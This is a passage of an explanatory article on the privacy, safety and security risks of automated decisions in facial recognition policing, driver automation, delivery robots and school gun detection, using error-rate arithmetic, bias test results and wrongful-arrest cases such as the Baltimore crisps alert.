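# Privacy, security and safety risks of letting AI systems decide in surveillance, transport and robotics

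## Which decisions are machines making in public places, and how do they make them?

Automated decision systems in public places sense the people and things around them, make estimates from what they sense, and act on those estimates or prompt a person to act. Three kinds are in ordinary civilian use. Surveillance systems pick out faces, objects or vehicles and report them to the police or to staff in shops and schools. Driving systems steer and brake cars. Mobile robots deliver goods, clean floors or help in homes while people move about near them. All of them make errors, gather data about bystanders and are vulnerable to attack. People disagree about how much of a decision to hand to such machines, and what evidence should be required first.

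### A van, a taxi and a robot

On a Monday in May 2026, the Metropolitan Police set up a van, temporary cameras and warning signs on a street in Victoria, central London. The cameras were used for live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist in real time. Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) describes two alerts. After the first, officers briefly questioned a man and let him go; the police later said the alert related to court-imposed restrictions, not an arrest warrant. About half an hour later, after a second alert, two officers handcuffed a man in a grey hoodie and took him into custody.

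Facial recognition software flags possible matches to a police watchlist, and an officer decides how to respond. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, the software finds a face in an image, turns its features into a set of numbers called a template, and compares that template with others in a database to get a similarity score. In Victoria, the watchlist held about 17,000 people, most of them from custody photographs. If a score passes a set threshold, officers receive an alert with the camera image and the watchlist image. For the BBC's *Facial scanning cuts crime at a low cost, Met says*, police added a reporter's photograph to a watchlist as a demonstration. She scored 0.7 against a threshold of 0.64, and the officers' handsets bleeped before she reached the van. According to a document published by the UK Parliament, an officer who receives an alert judges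 first whether it is reasonable, then whether to approach the person, and only then what else to do.

When a driverless taxi turns across traffic at a junction, with a cyclist coming the other way and a pedestrian at the kerb, no human approves the turn. Waymo (2026), which runs such taxis in American cities, says that cameras read the traffic light and that lidar measures distances by sending out laser pulses and timing their return. Radar tracks speed and works in rain and snow, and microphones often pick up a siren before the ambulance is in view. Waymo says the software then locates the car on a detailed map made in advance, identifies the objects around it, predicts the many paths each might take, and chooses the car's speed and path through the junction.

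Suppose a wheeled robot is carrying groceries along a pavement when a child runs out of a shop. Its sensors register something ahead, and its software estimates how far away the thing is, how fast it is moving and how likely it is to be a person. Its engineers have written a rule that the robot must slow down if a person is within three metres and stop if a person is within one. The child comes within one metre, so the motors cut out. In Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 1* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield wrote that engineers ought to prove the safety of machines such as home-help robots, delivery drones and driverless cars, as they do for aircraft autopilots.

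All three machines follow the same steps. Sensors collect data, software produces an estimate with some kind of score, and a threshold or planning rule turns that estimate into an action. People make choices at every step, starting with where the camera stands and which sensors the car carries. The estimate usually comes from a model trained on examples, so developers shape it by choosing the examples. The Home Office guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) warns that a system trained on too few pictures of Black people may misidentify them more often. Police choose the watchlist and also set the threshold, which the guide lets them do "according to operational circumstances". For the car and the robot, engineers write or train the planning rule long before the machine has to act on it.

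The estimate is the hardest step to inspect. Winfield objected that nobody can look inside a trained neural network and see why it gave a particular answer. A threshold is easier to inspect because someone chose the number and can be asked to defend it.

### Two kinds of error, and the setting that trades them

A false positive is a report of something that is not there, such as an alert for a wanted person when the passer-by is someone else. A false negative is a failure to report something that is there, such as a wanted person who walks by without an alert or a pedestrian the car does not detect. The threshold affects how often each error occurs. If police lower it, weaker resemblances trigger alerts, so the system finds more wanted people but also flags more strangers. Raising it means the system finds fewer wanted people and flags fewer strangers.

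How much this matters depends on the base rate, which is how common the target is among everything the system examines. The table uses an invented crowd of 100,000 people, 10 of them wanted, and a camera with three possible settings. The error rates are also invented, but they are of the same order as those in the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a test of one police system by Britain's national measurement institute.

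| Setting | Share of wanted people found | False alerts per unwanted passer-by | Wanted people found | Wanted people missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 95% | 1 in 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 100 | 9% |
| Middle threshold | 90% | 1 in 5,000 | 9 | 1 | 20 | 31% |
| High threshold | 80% | 1 in 50,000 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 80% |

(The half people are averages over many such days.)

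At the middle setting the camera wrongly flags only one unwanted passer-by in 5,000, which sounds excellent, and yet about two alerts in three point at the wrong person. Both statements are true. There are 99,990 chances to make the one error and only 10 chances to get a hit. In general, if $b$ is the base rate, $h$ the share of wanted people found and $f$ the rate of false alerts among everyone else, the share of alerts that are correct is

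$$\frac{bh}{bh+(1-b)f}$$

With $b$ at 1 in 10,000, this gives the 31% in the table. If the same camera, at the same setting, scans a crowd in which 1,000 of the 100,000 people are wanted, about 98% of its alerts are correct. An accuracy figure without a base rate is therefore little help in judging how likely an alert is to be correct.

Wanted people seem to be rare in real crowds. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*, Suffolk police recorded 82,590 faces in three operations in August 2026 and made four arrests, two of them during a deployment that produced no alerts. Even when wanted people are rare, a camera can avoid large numbers of errors if its false-alert rate is low enough. The Metropolitan Police reports ten false alerts in more than 3 million scans over a year.

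Moving from the low to the high threshold in the table spares 98 people a false alert and lets 1.5 more wanted people through. Whether that is worthwhile depends on who is on the watchlist and what officers do to the people they stop, so testing the software cannot settle it. A longer watchlist also produces more false alerts, because the software compares each passer-by with every face on it. The National Physical Laboratory treats the false-alert rate as roughly proportional to the number of images, as long as the rate is small. On that basis, a watchlist ten times as long would increase the false alerts in the middle row from 20 to about 200.

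False negatives are hard to count on the street because a wanted person whom the camera misses walks on unnoticed. Police reports that list only alerts and arrests therefore leave these misses out. To measure them, testers plant people whose identity they know. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, sent extras from acting agencies and teenage police cadets through the crowds at five police deployments in London and Cardiff, then ran the footage against a watchlist that contained their photographs.

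Cars and robots face the same trade-off, though it is less clear-cut. SAE International (2021), the engineering body whose standard supplies most of the vocabulary of automated driving, gives the example of a driverless car that stops for an empty bag in its lane because the bag looks too large to drive over. A planner that brakes for every doubtful shape will keep stopping in traffic, where a sudden stop is itself a hazard, but if it brakes only when the evidence is strong, it will eventually drive on when it should have stopped. The pavement robot's one-metre rule is a similar threshold, and widening it to two metres would mean more unnecessary stops but fewer minor injuries to pedestrians.

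### How much the machine settles

Delegation means letting a machine's output determine, to varying degrees, what happens to people, either directly or because whoever receives the output usually acts on it.

At the lowest level of automation, the machine only advises, as in retrospective facial recognition. Police submit a stored image of an unknown person, and the software searches a database of known faces and returns a list of the most similar ones. A trained operator reviews the list, and an investigating officer makes further checks. The version Mansfield tested had no similarity threshold and returned a fixed number of top candidates, so a search would produce names even if the right person was not in the database.

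Next, the machine raises an alert that people act on, as the van in Victoria did. An alert is more pressing than a list because the person is walking away and the officer has seconds to compare two pictures. The Metropolitan Police is now putting cameras on lampposts as well as vans, with plans for the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* describes officers monitoring these cameras remotely, with the cameras running only while officers are present. This extends the system to more streets without delegating more of the decision to it, provided the officers judge each alert themselves. If they stop almost everyone the software flags, the software is close to making the decision, whatever the written procedure requires.

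A machine may also act unless a human intervenes, as in driver assistance, where the system steers and brakes but a human remains the driver and must watch the road. SAE International uses the word "supervise" for the human's job of watching the feature and correcting it, for instance by braking when the cruise control follows another car too closely through a bend.

Finally, some machines act alone. An automated driving system performs the whole driving task within stated conditions. The pavement robot also acts alone, since nobody approves its individual turns and stops. A robot followed by an attendant holding a stop button would belong with driver assistance instead.

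Car buyers can easily confuse driver assistance with automation. SAE International defines levels of driving automation from 0 to 5, and NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, sums up Levels 0 to 2 for motorists as "You drive, you monitor". At Level 3 the system drives, but the person in the driver's seat must take over when prompted. At Level 4 the occupants are passengers within a limited service area, and at Level 5 they are passengers everywhere. NHTSA states that every vehicle on sale in the United States requires the driver's full attention at all times, so Americans can't yet buy vehicles with the higher levels of automation, although they can ride in them.

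Driver assistance is sometimes mistaken for self-driving. In May 2016, a Tesla hit a lorry, killing the Tesla's driver. *Right to Life, Liberty and Security of Persons* (Stahl and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the first known fatal crash involving a self-driving car, but the car was running Autopilot, which Tesla classes as driver assistance. The Florida Highway Patrol concluded that the driver had not been paying attention. It is harder to say whether the driver or the design that relied on him was to blame. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* argues that a person who has watched a car handle stop signs correctly for months will stop looking at them, and that telling drivers to concentrate does not solve this problem.

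People also set limits in advance on when a system can act alone. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as roads, area, weather, speed and time of day. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. The limits of a domain can be unclear. A system that needs visible lane markings may get through a short faded stretch by following the car in front, but may be unable to continue if the markings stay hidden. A Level 4 vehicle then brings itself to a stable stop, which may be on the shoulder or, in some cases, in its own lane.

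When such a vehicle cannot proceed, it can request remote assistance from people who give it information or guidance. In SAE International's example, a remote worker looks through the car's cameras, recognises the object ahead as a bag and tells the car to go on. The car still does the driving. If the remote worker steers or brakes in real time, that is remote driving, which SAE's standard does not count as automation. A driverless taxi may therefore depend on human judgement in the situations that are hardest for its software.

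### Privacy, safety and security

Delegating decisions in this way puts privacy, safety and security at risk. Everyone within range of the sensors can lose privacy, including people about whom the machine never reports anything. People can be injured or killed wherever a machine moves, and also where an alert sends armed or hurried people towards someone. Safety means freedom from unacceptable harm caused by error, failure or circumstance, and it can fail even when nobody is attacking the machine. Security here means a machine's resistance to people who try to deceive it, take it over or steal its data, although police use the word for protecting the public from crime.

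In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian who was crossing between junctions. Investigators of this safety failure found that the software could not correctly classify her or predict her path, and that the test driver had been distracted by her phone. Stahl and colleagues illustrate security risks with smart home hubs, which control heating, locks and appliances. Researchers had found weaknesses in hubs at three companies operating across Europe. An intruder who gets into a hub could interfere with a smoke detector or a door lock, even though no part of the system has broken down. A household may suffer the same harm from a fault as from an intrusion, but the remedies differ because better testing does little to stop an intruder and encryption does not help a car recognise a pedestrian.

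A machine can do well on one of privacy, security and safety and badly on another. Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, objects to live facial recognition because it checks crowds of people who aren't suspected of anything, and perfect accuracy would not resolve that objection. The police reply that the software deletes a passer-by's facial template almost at once, which addresses privacy, not accuracy. Waymo's Jaguar taxis each carry 29 cameras, which film the streets however rarely the cars crash. A stranger with the right password could drive the grocery robot into the road even if it had gone years without touching anyone.

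## How often does facial recognition pick the wrong person, and what follows?

Live facial recognition checks faces against a watchlist of some thousands of people, and a mistake may lead officers to stop the wrong person in the street. When police instead run a retrospective search through millions of stored photographs, a mistake can make a suspect of someone who lives hundreds of miles from the crime. Police report very few false alerts from live cameras, and the best-documented wrongful arrests have followed retrospective searches.

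### How software compares two faces

Both uses depend on templates, the sets of numbers that stand for faces. In most current systems a neural network produces the template, typically a list of a few hundred numbers. Developers train the network on many photographs of the same people, adjusting it until two pictures of one person give similar lists and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. To compare two templates $a$ and $b$, many systems measure the angle between them:

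$$s=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

A value near 1 means that the two lists point in almost the same direction, so the software rates the faces as very similar. Vendors often rescale this value before showing it to users. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the software behind Britain's national police database, warns that thresholds for different algorithms are not directly comparable. The settings of 0.64 on a London camera van and 0.8 on the national database are therefore on different scales.

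A similarity score also isn't the probability that two pictures show the same person. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Innocence Project made this point to a court in Reno, Nevada, where police had arrested Jason Killinger after a casino's cameras flagged him. According to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, a former casino guard swore that he received up to a dozen false alerts a day with similarity scores of 100%. He estimated that around half of all alerts were false, while the casino's security director estimated around 10%.

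The number of stored faces matters as much as the quality of the software. If a stranger's face wrongly passes the threshold against any one stored photograph with probability $\epsilon$, the chance of at least one false match among $N$ photographs is

$$1-(1-\epsilon)^N$$

If $\epsilon$ is 1 in 10 million, the chance of a false match is about 0.17% against a watchlist of 17,000, like the one in Victoria, and about 85% against the 19 million photographs in Britain's national database. The formula treats the comparisons as independent, which is not quite true, but it shows why a setting that works well on a camera van could produce a wrong name in most searches of a national database.

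### Live cameras in London and Perth

London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than 3 million faces between September 2024 and September 2025. Its annual report records 2,077 alerts, 10 of them false. The deployments led to 962 arrests, none after a false alert, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). Officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each.

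The Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* gives the final results of the force's five-month trial in 2026. The rates per alert in the table are calculated from the two forces' counts.

| | London, Sept 2024 to Sept 2025 | Western Australia, June to Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | over 3 million | 1,380,882 |
| Alerts | 2,077 | 292 |
| False alerts | 10 | 9 |
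| Arrests | 962 | 122 |
| False alerts as a share of faces | 0.0003% | 0.00065% |
| False alerts as a share of all alerts | 0.5% | 3.1% |

Police in London and Western Australia both publicise false alerts as a share of faces scanned, but an officer looking at an alert needs to know what share of alerts are wrong. About one alert in 200 was wrong in London, and about one in 32 in Western Australia. Officers in Western Australia therefore had more reason to doubt an alert, even though their force could also say that fewer than 0.001 per cent of scanned faces triggered a false one.

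Most of that gap comes from the number of correct alerts. London's cameras raised an alert for about one face in 1,400, and Western Australia's for about one in 4,700. Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation* puts the Australian watchlist at around 4,000 people, less than a quarter as long as the one in Victoria, so fewer people in the crowd could trigger a correct alert. A shorter list should also have produced fewer false alerts per face, but Western Australia had about twice as many as London. This difference could easily be chance, since the two trials had only nine and ten errors.

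South West Londoner reports, from the Metropolitan Police's deployment records, that the share of facial recognition alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. In a later statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the force reports 12 false alerts "last year" among more than 3 million faces. The force says it never sets the match threshold below 0.6 and typically uses 0.64.

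A correct alert does not always lead to an arrest or mean that officers had grounds for one. The London watchlist includes people under court-imposed conditions, such as sex offenders whom officers may want to check on. More than half of the city's alerts ended without an arrest. In Western Australia, alerts led officers to 146 registered sex offenders, which was more than the number of people officers arrested.

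The six brief encounters in London seem mild compared with that of Shaun Thompson, a Black anti-knife-crime activist. Cameras wrongly flagged him near London Bridge in February 2024, before the year the annual report covers. South West Londoner reports that officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded fingerprint scans and threatened him with arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents. Wilding (2026), in *The rise of facial recognition policing*, says the questioning lasted more than 20 minutes. Thompson took the force to the High Court, which ruled against him.

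### Eight false alerts out of ten

Eight of the ten people whom London's police cameras wrongly flagged in 2024–25 were Black. In their annual report, quoted in the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, the police said that this was "based on a very small sample size" and that any demographic imbalances were "not statistically significant". They did not name a statistical test in the quoted statement. Whether the imbalance is significant depends heavily on the share of Black people among those scanned, which the police did not give.

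If that share is $p$, and the system is equally likely to mistake any passer-by, the chance that at least eight of ten false alerts involve Black people is

$$P=\sum_{k=8}^{10}\binom{10}{k}p^k(1-p)^{10-k}$$

If half the crowd was Black, the chance is about 5.5%, just above the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance. It falls to 1.2% if the share was 40%, and to less than 0.01% if the share was 20%. On this test, the imbalance is statistically insignificant only if Black people made up roughly half or more of those scanned. A two-sided test, which would also count a surprising shortage of Black people, lowers that minimum share to about 44%.

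The crowds may not have been that mixed. Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, found that more than half of the 2024 deployments took place in areas with higher-than-average Black populations. Her examples include Thornton Heath, where 40% of residents are Black, Northumberland Park (36%) and Deptford High Street (34%). The crowds also included shoppers and commuters, so their makeup may have differed from that of the residents. But even if the crowds everywhere had resembled Thornton Heath's residents, the force's claim would fail the test above.

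A statistically significant result would still not identify the cause. The software may confuse Black faces more often, or the watchlist may contain many Black people, since a falsely matched person usually resembles the person on the list in ethnicity as well as in features. A non-significant result would be weak evidence that the system is fair. Suppose that 40% of the crowd is Black and that the system is twice as likely to falsely match a Black passer-by as any other passer-by. With ten false alerts, a test at the 5% level would detect the bias only if eight or more involved Black people, which would happen only about 12% of the time.

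The Metropolitan Police relies on Mansfield's 2023 study to say that its system is balanced across groups at the thresholds it uses. Pete Fussey, a researcher who had observed the force's early trials, told Wilding that the study had too little data to support a claim of no bias. At a strict threshold, false alerts are so rare that a test with a few hundred volunteers can hardly measure differences between groups. The differences become visible at looser settings.

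### A test of Britain's national database

British police forces run around 25,000 retrospective searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. They use an algorithm made by the German company Cognitec. To test it, the National Physical Laboratory took pictures of 401 volunteers and mixed one custody-style photograph of each with about 180,000 real custody images from the Metropolitan Police. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in this test database and 3,914 for people who were not.

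Without a threshold, the algorithm put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. This figure does not measure what happens in searches for people who aren't in the database, which can return only innocent people. The laboratory therefore repeated the analysis with five thresholds. In the table, a false positive is a search for someone absent from the database that returned at least one candidate.

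| Threshold | True matches found | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 raises the true match rate by seven percentage points but introduces false positives, almost entirely among Asian and Black people. At 0.80, the false positive rate for Black men was only 0.4%, so Black women account for nearly all of the high rate among Black subjects. By age, the rate was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41.

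At the strictest setting, 0.90, the algorithm also missed matches at different rates across groups. It found 98% of Asian subjects, 91% of White subjects and 87% of Black subjects. No threshold in the test gave the groups equal rates of both kinds of error, although the gaps were small at 0.85.

In a retrospective search, a false positive puts someone at risk whose photograph is already in the database. These false candidates usually share the ethnicity and sex of the person in the submitted picture, so the risk also depends on whose pictures police submit. To illustrate this, the laboratory reweighted its searches to match arrests in England and Wales. White men made up about 69% of those arrests but only 29% of the top-ranked false candidates at a threshold of 0.70. Asian men made up about 7% of arrests and 27% of the false candidates.

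These percentages do not apply directly to police work. The real database is about a hundred times larger than the test database, which should produce many more false positives at any given threshold. It may also have a very different ethnic mix, since the laboratory included equal numbers from six groups. The volunteers' pictures were mostly sharp and well posed, whereas police often search with poor CCTV stills. Blurred pictures change the scores of both true and false matches, and the laboratory says police may need to adjust the threshold for them.

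Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* (2026) summarises the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's regular comparisons of vendors' products. The most accurate algorithms now show very small differences between demographic groups, but most algorithms are still more likely to misidentify women, people with darker skin and the elderly. In the British test, however, older people had the lowest false-positive rate, so a police force cannot assume that one product's error pattern holds for another.

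### The threshold that police raised and lowered again

British police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the Home Office published the test. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, describes internal documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces. The council ordered a higher threshold, which significantly reduced the bias, according to the documents. It also cut the share of searches that returned possible matches from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads", and the council reversed the change the following month.

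The published figures do not show how many of the leads the forces lost were correct. If the pictures that police submit matched as reliably as the laboratory's, a strict setting that returned matches in 14% of searches would mean that about 15% of searches were for someone in the database. Nearly three quarters of the searches that returned possible matches at the lower setting would then have been for people who were not in it. But CCTV stills are worse than the test pictures, and a blurred picture of the right person may score below a strict threshold, so some of the lost leads were probably correct.

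The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold police now use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that at the operational setting the algorithm returns the true match in over 99% of searches where there is one. In the laboratory's results, the rate reaches 99% only at thresholds of 0.80 or below, which suggests that police use a threshold in that range. The differences between ethnic groups appear in the same range, and the Home Office acknowledges that, at the operational setting, the algorithm is more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

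The Home Office defends the system by pointing to the people who check its results. Police must treat a match as intelligence, not evidence, and both the operator and the investigating officer are supposed to look for other evidence before anyone acts. The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the system, and bought a replacement algorithm. It says independent tests found settings at which the new algorithm has no significant demographic variation, and it planned operational trials for early 2026. In April 2026, Wilding reported that the department was confident bias would no longer be a problem with the new system, but police were still searching with the old one in the cases he described.

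### Three wrongful arrests

According to the police chiefs' documents, by November 2025 no force had reported a wrongful arrest from a search of the national database. In January 2026 officers arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton for a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away, where he had never been. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that Thames Valley Police had matched his custody photograph with CCTV footage of another man of South Asian heritage. Choudhury, who has a beard, said the man in the footage had no facial hair and looked about ten years younger. Officers held him for nearly ten hours and released him at two in the morning.

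Alvi Choudhury's photograph was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, by his solicitor (Gould, 2026), lists warning signs that officers could have noticed, including the distance from the crime, his lack of convictions and the age of the photograph. Thames Valley Police told Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", but denied that it was unlawful, on the grounds that the investigating officers had made their own visual comparison. Police took another custody photograph of him, and he fears that it will lead to more false matches.

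In April 2025, a man bought a stolen car in Jacksonville, Florida, from someone he met in a grocery shop's car park, and he reported the crime when he found out. According to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*, investigators ran a surveillance image of the seller through facial recognition software, which flagged Jalil Richardson as an "85 percent match". Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and his time cards showed he had been at work during the sale. Police held him for 33 days in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges. Richardson said he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied that it was wrong to assume facial recognition had been the deciding factor.

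A different kind of mistake led to Angela Lipps's arrest. A woman had used stolen identities and fake identity cards to withdraw money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that police in neighbouring West Fargo searched with the photograph on one of the fake cards, and the software returned Lipps's social media picture. Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo police had also searched with surveillance photographs of the thief. The police chief at the time later explained that the photograph on a fake card need not show the person who uses it, so even a perfect match could have led to the wrong woman.

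Officers arrested Lipps in Tennessee in July 2025 while she was babysitting. She spent nearly six months in custody, although part of that time also involved unrelated probation violations. Prosecutors dropped the charges after her lawyer produced bank records supporting her account that she was in Tennessee during the thefts. In her lawsuit, she claims that a West Fargo investigator considered the same lead and declined to seek a warrant, according to FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*. In its answer, Fargo denied breaking the law and said its detectives had also used other methods. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* reports that the city also admitted having no written policy on facial recognition and no in-house training.

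All three could point to evidence that they had been elsewhere, and police could have checked it before the arrest with little effort. A later section explains why people who review a machine's matches miss such errors. Long candidate lists can add to the problem. Wilding reports that South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man whom officers had wrongly arrested even though he was only 32nd on the list of suggested matches.

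The ACLU has identified at least 15 people in the United States, including Richardson, whom police have arrested since 2019 based on false matches. Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research group, gave a figure of at least 16 in September 2026, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. Researchers can't calculate an error rate from these counts because there is no national record of how many searches American police run or how many arrests follow from them. The counts are also incomplete. Most of the known cases surfaced because someone went to a lawyer or a reporter, and a person whom police arrest and release may never learn that software picked them out. An ACLU lawyer said that police sometimes deliberately avoid making notes about their use of AI.

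### Why a photo line-up may not catch the error

In Richardson's case, the only other investigative step Reason could identify was showing a photo line-up to the witness and his brother. A line-up loses much of its value as independent confirmation when facial recognition has supplied the suspect.

Facial recognition software searches millions of faces for those most like the culprit's. If the culprit isn't in the database, it returns innocent people who resemble him. Police then put one of them in a line-up with "fillers", people known to be innocent. The software chose the suspect because he looks like the culprit, but police choose the fillers because they look like the suspect, so a witness comparing the photographs with a memory of the culprit is likely to pick the suspect even when he is innocent. The ACLU pointed out this flaw in a lawsuit for Robert Dillon, whom police arrested over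 an attempted child abduction in Jacksonville Beach although he lived 300 miles away.

In an invented example, a witness picks the real culprit 60% of the time when shown him, and picks an innocent suspect 10% of the time if police found that suspect through an unrelated tip. A positive identification then multiplies the odds of guilt by six. If the innocent suspect closely resembles the culprit, the witness may pick him 50% of the time, and an identification multiplies the odds by only 1.2. A second witness adds little because the resemblance misleads both. Phone records, receipts or time cards are better checks because they don't depend on what the suspect looks like.

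### What Detroit changed

Detroit police wrongfully arrested three people, all of them Black, after false facial recognition matches. They arrested Robert Williams and Michael Oliver after misidentifications in 2019. In 2023 they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, and held her for 11 hours on suspicion of robbery and carjacking. By then the department had a policy, adopted in 2019, that limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions and did not allow a match to be the sole basis for an arrest.

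The 2024 settlement of Williams's lawsuit barred Detroit police from arresting anyone on the basis of a match alone, or of a line-up that follows directly from one. Before holding a line-up, officers must have independent evidence that links the suspect to the crime. The settlement also required training and an audit of earlier cases.

Detroit police ran 136 facial recognition searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. Only one of the nine produced an investigative lead, and all nine were for Black men. The decline began before the settlement, so the new rules cannot explain all of it. The figures do not show whether the decline left any crimes unsolved. Victoria Camille, a member of the city's Board of Police Commissioners, welcomed the low number and said the technology should be a last resort.

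## What happens when a detector reports a weapon, a gunshot or a stolen car?

Weapon detectors, gunshot sensors and number-plate readers report an object or an event, and police often respond at once with guns drawn. Detectives usually have time to check a face match from a database before they arrest anyone, but police may have only minutes to respond to a report of a gun at a school. They have no name or alibi to check, only whoever is at the location or driving the car, so a false positive can quickly put someone's life in danger.

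### A packet of crisps at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, aged 16, was waiting with three friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, for a lift home from football practice. Their coach had given them Doritos. The county's schools use software from Omnilert, a Virginia company, to search their camera footage for visible guns. The software flagged Allen, and according to the students' later lawsuit it put the probability of a gun at 90%, as Matthews (2026) writes in *What is Omnilalert?*

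An investigation by Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, not to the packet alone, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news site. His hand was near his hip and held something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. Omnilert also blamed the lighting on the packet. When police showed Allen the image, he disagreed that it looked like a gun.

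An Omnilert employee reviewed the image and forwarded it to five people in the school system and ten in the county police. The times below come from the district, except for the dispatch time, which IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* cites from the lawsuit.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.04 pm | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7.05–7.06 pm | School safety staff and a police representative see no threat and cancel it |
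| 7.17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7.21 pm | The police dispatch officers |
| 7.23 pm | The first officers arrive |

The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video and enlarged the picture. The inspector general's office found that zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the separate cancellation message. The principal said she noticed that message only after police had cleared the grounds. According to the lawsuit, she had sent a screenshot to the school's officer, who forwarded it to the precinct. If the cancellation had removed the picture or marked it as cancelled, the screenshot would probably not have led to an armed response.

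The patrol officers were responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, which did not mention the doubt that had led three officials to cancel the alert. According to the lawsuit, as summarised in Simpson's *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (2026), eight officers arrived, several with guns drawn, ordered the four boys to their knees, and handcuffed and searched them. One officer thanked them for not running away, which he said "would have been a real problem". CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* describes police searching only one boy and places the cancellation after the search. The district's timeline and the inspector general's findings contradict that order.

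Omnilert and the school district both said at the time that the system had worked as intended. In a narrow sense it had, because the software flagged a doubtful object and people rejected the alert within two minutes. But the design also gave fifteen people a picture of a supposed gunman, which any of them could pass on. The district said it had trained administrators before switching the system on, but investigators could not verify this because the district kept no attendance logs. The investigators recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year.

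According to Kelleher's *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*, the lawyer for the four students, who are all Black, says every officer had photographs of one boy holding the packet. The students sued the company, the county, the police and school officials in November 2026, and no court has yet ruled on their claims. Omnilert apologised and said a cancelled alert must stay cancelled, while the district stood by the system (TMZ, *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up*, 2026).

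The inspector general's office found no racial bias, reasoning that the software analyzes moving objects and does not use race. This is weak evidence, because face-matching software need not use race either, and the algorithm behind Britain's national police database still produced far more false matches for Black women than for White people. A better test would compare false alerts per hour of footage across groups of students. Allen's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police if the boys had been White, which testing the software could not show.

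### Thousands of bags and almost no guns

Omnilert's reviewers filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged in Baltimore County. Of the alerts they forwarded to the schools between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required notifying the police. If both figures cover the same period, fewer than one flagged object in 2,500 required notifying the police. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* describes 99% of alerts as false positives, but Matthews points out that some of these involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

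Such a low rate is to be expected when the thing being detected is rare. Suppose a large school scans 2,000 bags a day for 180 days a year, two of those 360,000 bags contain a gun, and the scanner detects 90% of guns. The table shows the results at three invented false-positive rates.

| Bags wrongly flagged | False alerts per day | False alerts per year | Guns found per year | False alerts for each gun found |
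|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 36,000 | 1.8 | 20,000 |
| 1% | 20 | 3,600 | 1.8 | 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 360 | 1.8 | 200 |

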